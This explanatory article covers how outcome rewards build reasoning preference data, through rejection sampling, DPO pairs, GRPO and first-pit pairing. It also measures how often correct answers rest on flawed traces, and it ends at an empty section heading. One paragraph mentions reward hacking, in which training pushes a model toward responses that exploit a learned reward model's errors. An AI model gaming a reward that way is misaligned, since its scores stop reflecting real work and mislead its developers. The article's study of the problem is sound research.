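# Selecting Reasoning Samples by Answer Correctness: How Outcome Rewards Build Preference Data and Where They Fail

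## What does it mean to select reasoning samples by their answers?

A language model given a mathematics problem usually writes out some working, called a trace or chain of thought, before it states an answer. Developers train models further on such traces, and they usually select which ones the model should imitate by the final answer alone. A developer has the model attempt the same problem many times, and the attempts differ because the model picks each next word partly at random. A program or a second model, called the answer checker, then compares each final answer with the reference answer already on file for that problem. Attempts that match become examples to imitate, and the rest are either discarded or used as examples to avoid.

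The samples are sorted by their outcome reward. For a problem x and a response y, R(x, y) = 1 if the answer checker accepts the final answer in y, and 0 otherwise, regardless of the trace. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this definition and its main drawback, which is that the reward doesn't show which step caused the success or failure.

### Four attempts at one problem

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems for research on this kind of reasoning. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week, and 16 people share them equally. How many cookies does each person get? The reference answer is 6. Suppose a model produces these four samples.

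| Sample | Trace | Final answer | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen. 8 × 12 = 96 cookies. 96 ÷ 16 = 6. | 6 | 1 |
| B: unsound | There are 4 batches and 2 dozen. 4 + 2 = 6. | 6 | 1 |
| C: nearly sound | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen. 8 × 12 = 96 cookies. 96 ÷ 16 = 8. | 8 | 0 |
| D: hopeless | There are 16 people and 4 batches. 16 × 4 = 64. | 64 | 0 |

The outcome reward separates A and B from C and D. It gives A and B the same score, although B adds batches to dozens and never uses the number of people. It also scores C the same as D, although C's only error is in the last division. A teacher marking these by hand would probably rank C second.

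Sample B is a flawed positive: a trace that reaches the correct answer but contains at least one invalid step. It is also a lucky guess, the kind of flawed positive in which the answer matches the reference by chance and no derivation leads to it. The two can come apart. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, print a trace from one of their own models about a man who uses six face masks a day. The problem asks for his total over two days. The trace asserts that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies six by two and arrives at 12, which is right. The multiplication does derive the answer, so luck has little to do with it, but the sentence that justifies it is false. (They picked the example for its badness, so it carries no information about frequency.)

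Older papers often call such traces false positives, but that name better fits an error by the answer checker. A checker false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and a checker false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, give the simplest case of a checker false negative: a program that compares answers character by character may treat "0.5" as wrong when the reference answer is "1/2".

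Selecting reasoning samples by their answers assumes that traces leading to correct answers are of better quality than traces leading to wrong ones, as Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) state explicitly in *STaR*. This assumption is weaker when bad reasoning can easily reach the correct answer. In their addition problems, faulty working almost always gave a wrong sum. In their commonsense questions, which have five options, a blind guess is right about 20% of the time, and simple tricks such as comparing word meanings raise that to about 30%.

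The share of rewarded samples that are sound depends heavily on how often unsound reasoning reaches the reference answer. Suppose a model reasons soundly on one attempt in ten at a hard problem, and sound attempts always reach the reference. If unsound attempts reach it 1% of the time, about 92% of the rewarded samples are sound. If they reach it 20% of the time, only about 36% are. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023), which approaches the question through logic puzzles, likewise argues that a right answer indicates sound reasoning in arithmetic but not in most logical reasoning tasks, where poor reasoning often accompanies a right answer.

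### Scoring the answer or scoring the steps

The obvious alternative is a process reward, which depends on the quality of the reasoning steps. The simplest version adds up a score for each step. If each valid step in the table scores 1 and each invalid step scores 0, A gets 3, C gets 2, and B and D get 0. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) instead train a model to estimate the probability that each step is correct and multiply the estimates, so one bad step gives the whole trace a low score. Under that rule, C would score as low as B and D, and only A would score high. Under either rule, B no longer ties with A.

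Step labels are expensive, though. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI could grade final answers automatically but saw no simple way to do the same for steps. They hired labellers to mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, and ended with 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had 1,560 labelled solutions after discarding about a fifth of their set because annotators disagreed or the problem was ambiguous. By their count, an answer label takes one to four tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, while a written-out human solution takes hundreds.

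Researchers can label far more solutions by checking their answers than by having people review them. In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) generated 5.2 million traces with two open models and kept the 3.2 million that reached the expected answer. To train its reasoning model *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every one of 10,400 training steps, for a total of about 5.3 million scored responses. That is about seventy times the number of solutions that OpenAI's labellers reviewed.

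At this scale, the reference answers sometimes come from the models themselves. Moshkov and colleagues drew 540,000 problems from an online mathematics forum, but could extract a final answer from the discussion for only 190,000 of them. Another 260,000 were proof problems that they had rewritten as questions with answers. For those and the remaining 90,000, they used the most common answer among the models' own attempts as the reference. So for about two thirds of the problems, an attempt counted as correct if it matched the most common answer.

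A program that compares answers is instant, costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same response the same score, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training. The usual alternative is a learned reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people would prefer or which are right. Because this network only approximates the real goal, training can push a model towards responses that score well only because of the network's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. The DeepSeek team had seen this happen in large training runs, so for reasoning tasks they avoided learned reward models, both those that score answers and those that score steps.

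Training on answer labels alone also seems to sacrifice little accuracy. In the DeepMind comparison, a model trained only on whether its answers were right missed 23.5% of test problems, against 22.3% for a model trained to imitate full human solutions. Uesato and colleagues conclude that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and that process feedback suits the others. Many tasks lack such a measure. A proof has no final number to compare, and no program can check whether advice was helpful.

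### Three uses of the same label

The simplest use is rejection sampling, which means sampling many traces, keeping the ones with correct answers, and fine-tuning the model on them. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, drew 100 samples for each GSM8K training problem. With LLaMA-7B, a small open model, an average of 53 samples reached the right answer, but those contained only about five distinct sequences of equations, and the team kept one trace for each sequence. Fine-tuning on human solutions alone had given the model 35.9% accuracy on the test problems. Adding its own filtered samples raised that to 41.7%, and pooling samples from several models raised it to 49.3%. The filter also checked the steps in a limited way, by running each trace's calculations through Python and discarding traces with bad arithmetic.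 Sample B would have passed that check too, since 4 + 2 does equal 6.

Rejection sampling discards responses with wrong answers, whereas preference pairs use them. Each pair contains two responses to the same problem, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model to raise the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) chose responses with correct answers and rejected responses with wrong ones, without assuming any measure of whether the steps were valid. Over four rounds, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 81.6%. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) refers to correct-over-incorrect as the conventional configuration. In the cookie problem, this configuration allows four pairs: A over C, A over D, B over D, and B over C. The pair B over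 C trains the model to prefer a meaningless sum to a nearly perfect solution, and no pair compares A with B.

The method is also used outside mathematics. *Q-Reflector* (2026) describes a model that judges actions in a graphical interface from screenshots taken before and after each one. Its developers sampled five responses per case and paired those with the right verdict against those with the wrong one, which gave 559 pairs from 880 cases. The paper notes that a correct verdict does not guarantee a correct explanation.

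Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not use a fixed dataset. The model responds, the checker scores the responses, the training algorithm adjusts the model, and the adjusted model produces the next samples. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gave a reward of 10 for a correct response and 0 for any other, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to one problem, then scores each by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The four cookie samples have rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so A and B each get +1 while C and D each get −1. Training therefore pushes the model equally towards A's working and B's.

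### From verifiers to RLVR

Researchers first used answer-correctness labels to train a verifier, a separate model that judges solutions. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labeled each by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier to predict the label. At test time, the verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem, and the top one became the answer. The gain was about what they would have expected from making the solving model thirty times larger. *V-STaR* (2024) uses the later name for such a verifier, outcome-supervised reward model. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning and are still labeled correct.

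STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, turned the label on the solver itself. Zelikman and colleagues had a model write traces for a set of questions, kept those with correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the cycle with the improved model until progress stopped. With 6 billion parameters, the model reached 72.5% on the commonsense questions, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size. (The best version also used the answer as a hint on questions the model had failed; without hints it reached 68.8%.)

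They also showed why this filtering is close to reinforcement learning. The gradient of the expected reward, the direction in which to adjust the model, is an average over samples of 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(r̂, ŷ | x), where r̂ is the sampled trace, ŷ its answer and y the reference. The first factor is zero when the answer is wrong, so wrong samples contribute nothing, as if they had been filtered out. They left open the problem of how to filter out bad reasoning where guessing often succeeds.

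Researchers began applying preference pairs to reasoning in 2024. Pang and colleagues note that V-STaR had used preference optimisation only to train a verifier, while they applied it to the model that writes the traces. That November, Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI named RLVR and presented it as a simplified form of the bootstrapping that STaR had begun. They ran it on roughly 30,000 prompts, and the early gains were modest. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 84.3% to 87.6% for their 8-billion-parameter model and stayed at 93.5% for their 70-billion-parameter model.

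DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 and had a far larger effect. Its developers started from a model with no fine-tuning on human reasoning, rewarded correct final answers and a fixed layout, and placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. Training raised the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. These scores are pass@1, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses has the correct final answer. In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi wrote that RLVR underpins most open reasoning models. Process rewards had also become a research field of their own, but in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that reward models that judge only final answers still dominated conventional training.

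DeepSeek's own researchers have since described the method's limits. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) write that final-answer rewards took models from poor to near-perfect results on AIME and a similar contest within a year. But they add that a model can reach a correct answer through "flawed logic or fortunate errors", and that models trained this way still often write invalid proofs. For their theorem-proving model, they stopped using reference answers and trained a second model to grade whole proofs.

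## How are samples scored, paired and used in training?

In 2024, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University published a full procedure for turning answer labels into preference pairs. They started with Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, and used only the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K.

### From thirty samples to ten pairs

In each round, the current model writes 30 solutions to every problem. It is prompted to reason step by step and end with a line that begins "Final answer:", so that a program can find the answer without interpreting the reasoning. Solutions whose answer exactly matches the reference answer go into a list of winners, and the rest into a list of losers.

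A program then goes down both lists, pairing the first winner with the first loser, the second with the second, and so on until it has 10 pairs. When it reaches the end of a list, it starts again at the top. A problem with 3 winners and 27 losers still gives 10 pairs, in which each winner appears three or four times and no loser appears twice. Nothing ranks the winners against each other, so in the cookie problem the unsound sample B would appear in as many pairs as sample A.

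A problem gives no pairs if its list of winners or losers is empty. When all 30 samples were correct, Pang and colleagues had nothing to reject and dropped the problem for that round. Dropping problems where all 30 were wrong would have removed the ones the model could not yet solve. GSM8K includes a human-written solution to every problem, and they added it to the winners so that list was never empty. If the model always fails a problem, the human solution is the chosen response in all ten pairs. ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, has answers but no written reasoning to add, so they also dropped questions with no correct sample.

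Wrong answers become scarce as the model improves. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly each word is chosen, from 0.8 to 1.3 for the last two rounds, hoping to get enough wrong answers. Each GSM8K round produced 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.

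Training on these pairs produces a new model, which generates new samples for the same problems. Each round continues training from the latest model, whereas STaR restarted from the original model every time. Pairs from earlier rounds are not reused.

### The loss for one pair

The loss is the quantity that training reduces. Here it combines DPO with a second term. Write x for the problem, y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, where each response includes both the trace and the answer. Two log-ratios measure how far training has changed the probability of each response:

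d⁺ = log [ P(y⁺ | x) / Q(y⁺ | x) ]

d⁻ = log [ P(y⁻ | x) / Q(y⁻ | x) ]

P is the probability under the model in training. Q is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood at the start of the round. The loss for the pair is

L = −log σ( β (d⁺ − d⁻) ) − w · log P(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺|

The logarithms are natural, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With a smaller β, the model moves further from the reference, because the log-ratios must differ by more to lower the loss by the same amount. In the second term, |y⁺| is the length of the chosen response in tokens, and w is the term's weight. Without w, this term is the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response, averaged over its tokens, which is what ordinary fine-tuning reduces. Setting w to 0 gives plain DPO. Pang and colleagues tried values of w from 0.25 to 2 and settled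 on 1, with β at 0.1 on GSM8K.

For example, a pair partway through training might have d⁺ = +2 and d⁻ = −3. The chosen response is then about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the DPO part of the loss is about 0.47. The DPO part was 0.69 at the start of the round, when the two models were identical and both log-ratios were zero.

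The margin also determines how much the pair affects training. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), a paper on models that call tools they don't have, gives the gradient of the DPO loss, which weights each pair by 1 − σ(margin). The weight of this pair has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.38, so training gradually shifts toward pairs that the model separates less well.

The DPO part depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it does not measure whether the correct response has become more or less probable. If d⁺ were −1 and d⁻ were −6, the margin would again be 0.5 and the DPO loss again 0.47, but the correct response would have fallen to about 37% of its original probability. The second term, the likelihood term, is higher in this case. If the chosen response has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −40 in the first case, the term is 0.40. In the second case, the log-probability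 is 3 lower, at −43, and the term rises to 0.43.

This loss has no term for individual steps. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the label on the whole trace applies to every token in it. When sample C from the cookie problem is the rejected response, the loss pushes against the correct step "8 × 12 = 96" with the same weight as against the incorrect step "96 ÷ 16 = 8". The one exception is identical text at the start of both responses, which contributes equally to d⁺ and d⁻ and cancels out. Samples A and C share their first two steps word for word, so in the pair A over C the DPO part of the loss acts only on the last division. Separate samples seldom match for that long, and in the pair B over C nothing cancels.

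### What the likelihood term and the extra rounds added

The GSM8K results are now mainly of historical interest, but they give an unusually clear comparison of ways to use the same labelled samples.

| Training method | GSM8K test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.6% |
| Plain DPO after fine-tuning on the winners | 60.3% |
| Plain DPO | 61.8% |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | 63.5% |
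| Fine-tuning on the winners only | 65.2% |
| DPO with likelihood term, round 1 | 73.1% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% |

Plain DPO scored 61.8%, fine-tuning on the winners 65.2% and the combined loss 73.1%. All three used the first round's samples, so the differences come from the loss. Plain DPO did worse than fine-tuning on the winners even though it also trained on the losers, and fine-tuning on the winners before DPO did not fix this.

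Pang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the probabilities that each model gave to winners and losers during training. Fine-tuning on the winners also raised the probability of the losers, until the two were close. This is unsurprising because a wrong solution to a word problem shares most of its language, and often most of its steps, with a right one. Plain DPO kept widening the gap between winners and losers, but the winners became less probable. Because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, other responses gain probability when winners and losers both lose it, and nothing in plain DPO makes those other responses correct. Adding the likelihood term made winners more probable and losers less probable.

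These curves fit the accuracy figures but do not prove the cause, and results on the other two test sets complicate the explanation a little. On MATH, a set of competition problems, plain DPO left accuracy about where it started, at 12.4%, and plain DPO after fine-tuning on the winners reached only 10.5%. The combined loss reached 17.7% after one round and 20.8% after three. But on ARC-Challenge, plain DPO scored 82.8%, compared with 79.8% for fine-tuning on the winners, even though the probability of the winners barely rose. The combined loss still did best, at 84.8% after one round, although some winners must have been lucky guesses because the questions have only about four options.

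The extra rounds helped both by adding data and by drawing samples from an updated model. Doubling the number of first-round pairs raised GSM8K accuracy only from 73.1% to 74.8%, while a second round with fresh samples raised it to 78.0%. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes several other projects that got much stronger results by collecting new pairs with the updated model than by running DPO on a fixed set. But the benefit ran out quickly. The fourth round added half a percentage point, or about seven of the 1,319 test problems, which is well within chance variation.

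### Rejecting only the first wrong step

A rejected trace usually contains some good steps, and the answer label can help locate the bad one. In *SELF-EXPLORE*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) started from whole-trace pairs like those above. They then had the model continue each rejected trace four times from each step in turn, stopping at the first step from which none of the four continuations reached the reference answer. They called this step the "first pit".

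The pit alone becomes the rejected response. The steps before it move into the prompt, and the chosen response is a complete correct continuation from the same point. In sample C, continuations would probably reach 6 from "8 × 12 = 96" but not from "96 ÷ 16 = 8". The new prompt would contain the question and the first two steps, and the rejected response would be only the last division. If every step of a wrong solution has some continuation that reaches the answer, the solution has no pit and the pair is thrown away.

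For DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised GSM8K accuracy from 74.83% with whole-trace pairs to 78.47%, and MATH accuracy from 34.92% to 37.68%. Most of the GSM8K gain depended on rejecting only the pit. When Hwang and colleagues also rejected everything after it, accuracy was 75.89%. They argue that the steps after an error are often sound given the wrong number they start from, so discouraging them damages reasoning that the model should keep. The chosen response, however, needed the full continuation. With only the next correct step, accuracy was 75.74%.

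The method still never checks whether a step is valid. It marks a valid step as a pit if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model, and it misses an invalid step if one continuation corrects the error or reaches the right number by chance. The result also depends on how many continuations the model generates. In wrong MATH solutions by Mistral-7B, the pit came at step 1.86 on average with 4 continuations per step and at step 3.13 with 32, so many of the steps marked with 4 were ones the model could recover from. Using 32 did not improve accuracy, however, and Hwang and colleagues suggest that a step from which the model rarely recovers may be worth avoiding even if it is not strictly wrong.

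Agents that operate software allow a more direct form of pairing. *What Broke & Why* recommends finding two attempts that reached the same state of a web page and then diverged, and pairing the action that passed a check with the one that failed it. In its example of a failed action, an agent sets a priority field to Low when the goal specified High. Because the check applies to each action, this method doesn't rely on the final outcome alone, and it doesn't penalize the steps that led both attempts to that page.

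### Who writes the two responses?

Pang and colleagues took nearly all their winning responses and all their losing ones from the model being trained. Both responses in a pair therefore started out reasonably probable under the model, and the researchers did not know whether the likelihood term would matter for responses from other sources. Many later projects mix responses from several sources.

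In *InfiAlign*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2025) took every chosen response from a stronger model, such as DeepSeek-R1, and every rejected response from the 7-billion-parameter model they were training. They picked the problems with the longest solutions, assuming these were the hardest, had their own model attempt them, and kept its longest wrong answers. This gave only 9,000 to 10,000 pairs across mathematics, code and science. They cite earlier work in which chosen responses from a much stronger model gave better results on hard problems. This method also ensures that every problem has a correct response to use as the chosen one, because the stronger model has already solved it.

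Plain DPO gave mixed results when Cai and colleagues applied it to two versions of their model, one fine-tuned on 92,000 examples and the other on 165,000. The first gained 4.6 points on AIME 2024 and 0.7 on AIME 2025. The second gained 5.3 points on AIME 2025 but lost 2.5 on AIME 2024, and its average over six tests fell from 57.5% to 57.2%. Both lost about three points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. One possible reason is that the two answers in each pair differ in authorship as well as correctness, so a model can lower the loss by writing more like DeepSeek-R1 without learning what was wrong with its own answer.

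A small experiment by Hwang and colleagues suggests that closeness to the trained model matters too. They trained Mistral-7B on 5,800 first-pit pairs and varied which model found the pits and wrote the correct continuations. GSM8K accuracy was 68.5% with Mistral's own continuations and 69.1% with GPT-4's. It was only 66.8% with DeepSeekMath's, although DeepSeekMath solved more problems than Mistral (71.4% against 63.7%). So continuations from a stronger model can help, but a moderately stronger model may not make up for its unfamiliar style. The differences are only one to two points on 1,319 problems, so this is weak evidence.

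### Which samples make a useful pair?

A set of 30 samples allows up to 225 pairs of a winner and a loser, so a developer who wants ten has to choose, and no common rule for choosing has emerged. Pang and colleagues took pairs in order. Hwang and colleagues, when they built their initial pairs, matched each correct solution with the wrong one whose text differed from it most. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*, argue the opposite, that the most informative wrong response has only minor differences from a correct one. The loss gives their view some support, because the shared opening text cancels and the training signal comes from where the responses differ.

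Another option is to reject the wrong answer that the model gives most often. For a set of factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used the reference answer as the chosen response and the most frequent wrong answer among 16 samples as the rejected one. A frequent wrong answer is a better target than a rare one because removing it changes more of the model's behaviour.

Developers also select problems by difficulty. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on the Ling models, describes building pairs from problems that the model solves with moderate probability, for example between 0.2 and 0.6. A separate reward model then scores the responses, and the highest-scoring one becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. *DT-Guard* (2026), which trains a model to classify unsafe requests, likewise builds pairs only from cases where the model gives different answers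 on repeated attempts. The paper argues that DPO suits a model that can already produce the right answer but does so inconsistently.

*Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models for machine-checked formal reasoning, compared DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on shared datasets, and its results fit this argument. Both versions of its 4-billion-parameter model solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO version alone solved another 25, and the fine-tuned version alone solved another 8. DPO consistently improved how reliably the model solved problems and the quality of its traces, but hardly any of the gains came from newly solved problems.

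Some recipes use the sets that Pang and colleagues discarded. *CoME* (2026), a system that operates mobile phones, adds a second score for the intermediate reasoning. When every sample reaches the correct action, the trace with the best reasoning becomes the chosen response, and one that got there through invalid steps becomes the rejected response. This is the comparison between A and B, which cannot be made from answer labels. When every sample fails, a stored correct trace becomes the chosen response, much like the human solutions in GSM8K.

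### Pairs in recent models

Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from April 2025, was trained partly on pairs of correct and incorrect traces. Xu and colleagues first collected about 10 million traces from other models, mostly DeepSeek-R1, with around eight for each new question. A checker marked the answers, and a second model re-examined every trace marked wrong in case its answer was correct. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the correct traces, then used the incorrect ones to build preference pairs. For each question at high-school level or above, correct traces became the chosen responses and incorrect traces became the rejected ones.

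The DPO stage raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, averaged over three runs, from 43.3% to 50.0%, a gain of two of its 30 problems. On MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, accuracy rose from 89.3% to 93.6%. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward then raised the scores to 57.5% on AIME and 94.6% on MATH-500. Pang and colleagues' model, eighteen times larger and less than a year older, had reached 20.8% on the full MATH test. Plain DPO, without the likelihood term, worked for Xu and colleagues, possibly because their model had already been trained extensively on correct traces from the same source.

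NVIDIA tested pairs closer to the 2024 recipe in an appendix to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 2,000 mathematics and science problems, which gave about 50,000 preference samples. The loss kept a likelihood term, with w at 0.2, and added a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. After 50 training steps, accuracy rose from 80.9% to 84.6% on the 2025 AIME and from 65.2% to 69.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correctness labels may not account for all of these gains, because some pairs instead penalised attempts to use unavailable tools. Such attempts fell from 8.3% of GPQA responses to 0.7%. The released model doesn't use DPO, since reinforcement learning had already achieved comparable results. NVIDIA explored it anyway because it was simple and needed little compute.

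The method was still in use in July 2026, when Jang, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO*, trained a model to turn questions into database queries, aiming to have it reason only when reasoning helps. For each question they drew 16 responses with a reasoning trace and 16 without, and marked a query as correct if it returned the right result. If responses without reasoning succeeded more often, they paired a correct one, as the chosen response, with a failed one that used reasoning. If responses with reasoning succeeded more often, they did the reverse. When all 32 were correct, they still formed a pair and chose the response without reasoning because it was shorter. They discarded questions on which all 32 failed.

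On Spider, a standard test of such queries, this raised accuracy from 85.3% to 86.2%. But DPO reduced the accuracy of a version trained to reason on every question, from 84.6% to 69.1% when it gave its single most probable answer and from 87.1% to 83.3% when it took a majority vote over eight samples. Both versions were trained with the plain DPO loss. Jang and colleagues don't isolate the cause of the fall, but it resembles what plain DPO did to Llama-2 on MATH after fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues' success shows that the likelihood term isn't always necessary, but the fall on Spider is a good reason to watch the probability of the chosen responses when leaving it out.

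### The same label in GRPO

DeepSeek's researchers introduced GRPO in 2024, and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) calls it a dominant method for RLVR. It forms no explicit pairs, but scores each response against its group. For a group with rewards r₁ to r_G, the score of response i, known as its advantage, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

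When rewards are only 1 or 0, GRPO's advantages depend only on the share of correct responses in the group. If that share is p, the rewards have mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), so a correct response gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). In a group of eight with one correct response, that response gets +2.65 and each of the seven wrong ones gets −0.38. With seven correct and one wrong, each correct response gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. The rarer result therefore gets the larger advantage in absolute value. The scale of the reward makes no difference, and the +1 and −1 that Xu and colleagues used produce the same advantages as 1 and 0.

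Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the others, within limits. For each response, the algorithm computes the ratio ρ between its current probability and its probability when the model wrote it. It then maximises the group average of the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where A is the response's advantage and clip keeps the ratio between the two bounds. With ε at 0.2, raising a correct response's probability by more than 20% does not increase the objective any further. The objective usually also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which has an effect similar to that of β in DPO.

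Just as a DPO label applies to the whole response, every token in a response gets the same advantage, which *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) calls coarse-grained credit assignment.

The resemblance to preference pairs goes further than that. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, the GRPO update for a group is

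(√(mn) / K) × (average gradient of the correct responses − average gradient of the wrong ones)

Here K is the group size, m is the number of correct responses, n is the number of wrong ones, and each gradient is the direction that makes a response more probable. The difference between the two averages equals the average difference over all correct-wrong pairs, so GRPO in effect trains on every correct response against every wrong one. For the four cookie samples, these are the same four pairs that the conventional DPO configuration allows, including B over C.

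DPO and GRPO differ in how much each pair counts. In DPO, the weight of a pair shrinks as the model learns to separate the two responses. In GRPO, all pairs in a group have equal weight, and the group counts most when half its responses are correct. The factor √(mn)/K is 0.5 for four correct out of eight, 0.33 for one out of eight, and 0 for none. GRPO also normally trains on fresh samples from a recent version of the model, whereas DPO can train on stored pairs for a whole round or an entire training stage.

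When a group has only two responses, one right and one wrong, their advantages are +1 and −1, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as essentially a DPO-style contrast. The guide uses this to explain a reported result that groups of two can match groups of 16. It says groups of two work best when the model solves between 30% and 70% of attempts. At a success rate of 10%, a group of two contains both a success and a failure only 18% of the time, compared with about 81% for a group of 16.

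In GRPO, a group with identical rewards has the same effect as an empty list. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the samples. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates this with a fixed budget of eight responses per question, which is too few for a hard question and more than an easy one needs. Xu and colleagues had this problem with their small model, which sometimes needed 128 attempts to solve a difficult problem once. They drew extra samples for such problems, kept every correct response and added an equal number of randomly chosen wrong ones. They also removed problems that the model solved more than about half the time. Pang and colleagues could fill an empty list with a human solution, but standard GRPO uses only the model's own responses, so the model learns nothing from a problem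 until it produces a correct answer.

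## How often does a correct answer rest on faulty reasoning?

All of these methods give correct answers the same label, so the quality of the selected data depends on how many of those answers come with unsound traces. Finding out requires reading the traces, which Uesato and colleagues had annotators do in 2022 for ten models that solved GSM8K word problems.

### Marking the first major mistake

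Each annotator saw a problem, the human-written solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A step had a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if the model would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. Only 21 of 91 candidate annotators passed the entry test. For each model, two annotators checked solutions to 200 problems that it had answered correctly. The trace error rate is the share of these solutions with a marked step, so it measures flawed positives directly.

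One flawed trace concerns a seller who aims to sell 120 crates of bread and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18. The sales total 65, so the seller misses the target by 55. The model wrote the total as 55 and subtracted it from 120 to get 65. It then mistook 65 for the number of crates sold and subtracted that from 120, which cancelled out the first mistake and gave the correct answer of 55.

The table compares models trained only on answer correctness with models trained first on human solutions. Each model generated 96 solutions to every problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model trained on answer labels selected one. The majority vote finds the most common answer and picks a random solution that reaches it. In the last two rows, the same reward model also supplied the reward during training.

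| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong final answers | Flawed traces among correct answers (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correctness only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Answer correctness only | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Reinforcement learning with reward model, no human solutions | Reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
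| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with reward model | Reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |

With majority voting, the model trained on answers alone was almost as accurate as the one trained on human solutions, but its traces were flawed more often, 19.8% against 11.4%. These figures are uncertain, so each has a range. The lower end counts only traces that both annotators marked as flawed, and the upper end counts traces that either marked. For the model trained on answers alone, the annotators agreed on only about a quarter of the traces that at least one of them marked. Still, its rate of flawed traces was higher at both ends of the range.

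The reward model greatly reduced flawed reasoning, although it was trained only on answer labels. After each step, it predicted whether the solution would end in the right answer. These predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but the answer labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the reward model found it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. Training against the reward model and using it to choose solutions brought the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning down to 5.5% without human solutions and 3.4% with them. In the 3.4% case, no trace was marked as flawed by both annotators.

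So answer labels can lead to mostly sound traces if they are first used to train a model that reads the steps. But Uesato and colleagues warn against generalising this result, because in grade-school arithmetic a wrong step seldom leads to the right number.

### Six kinds of flawed positive

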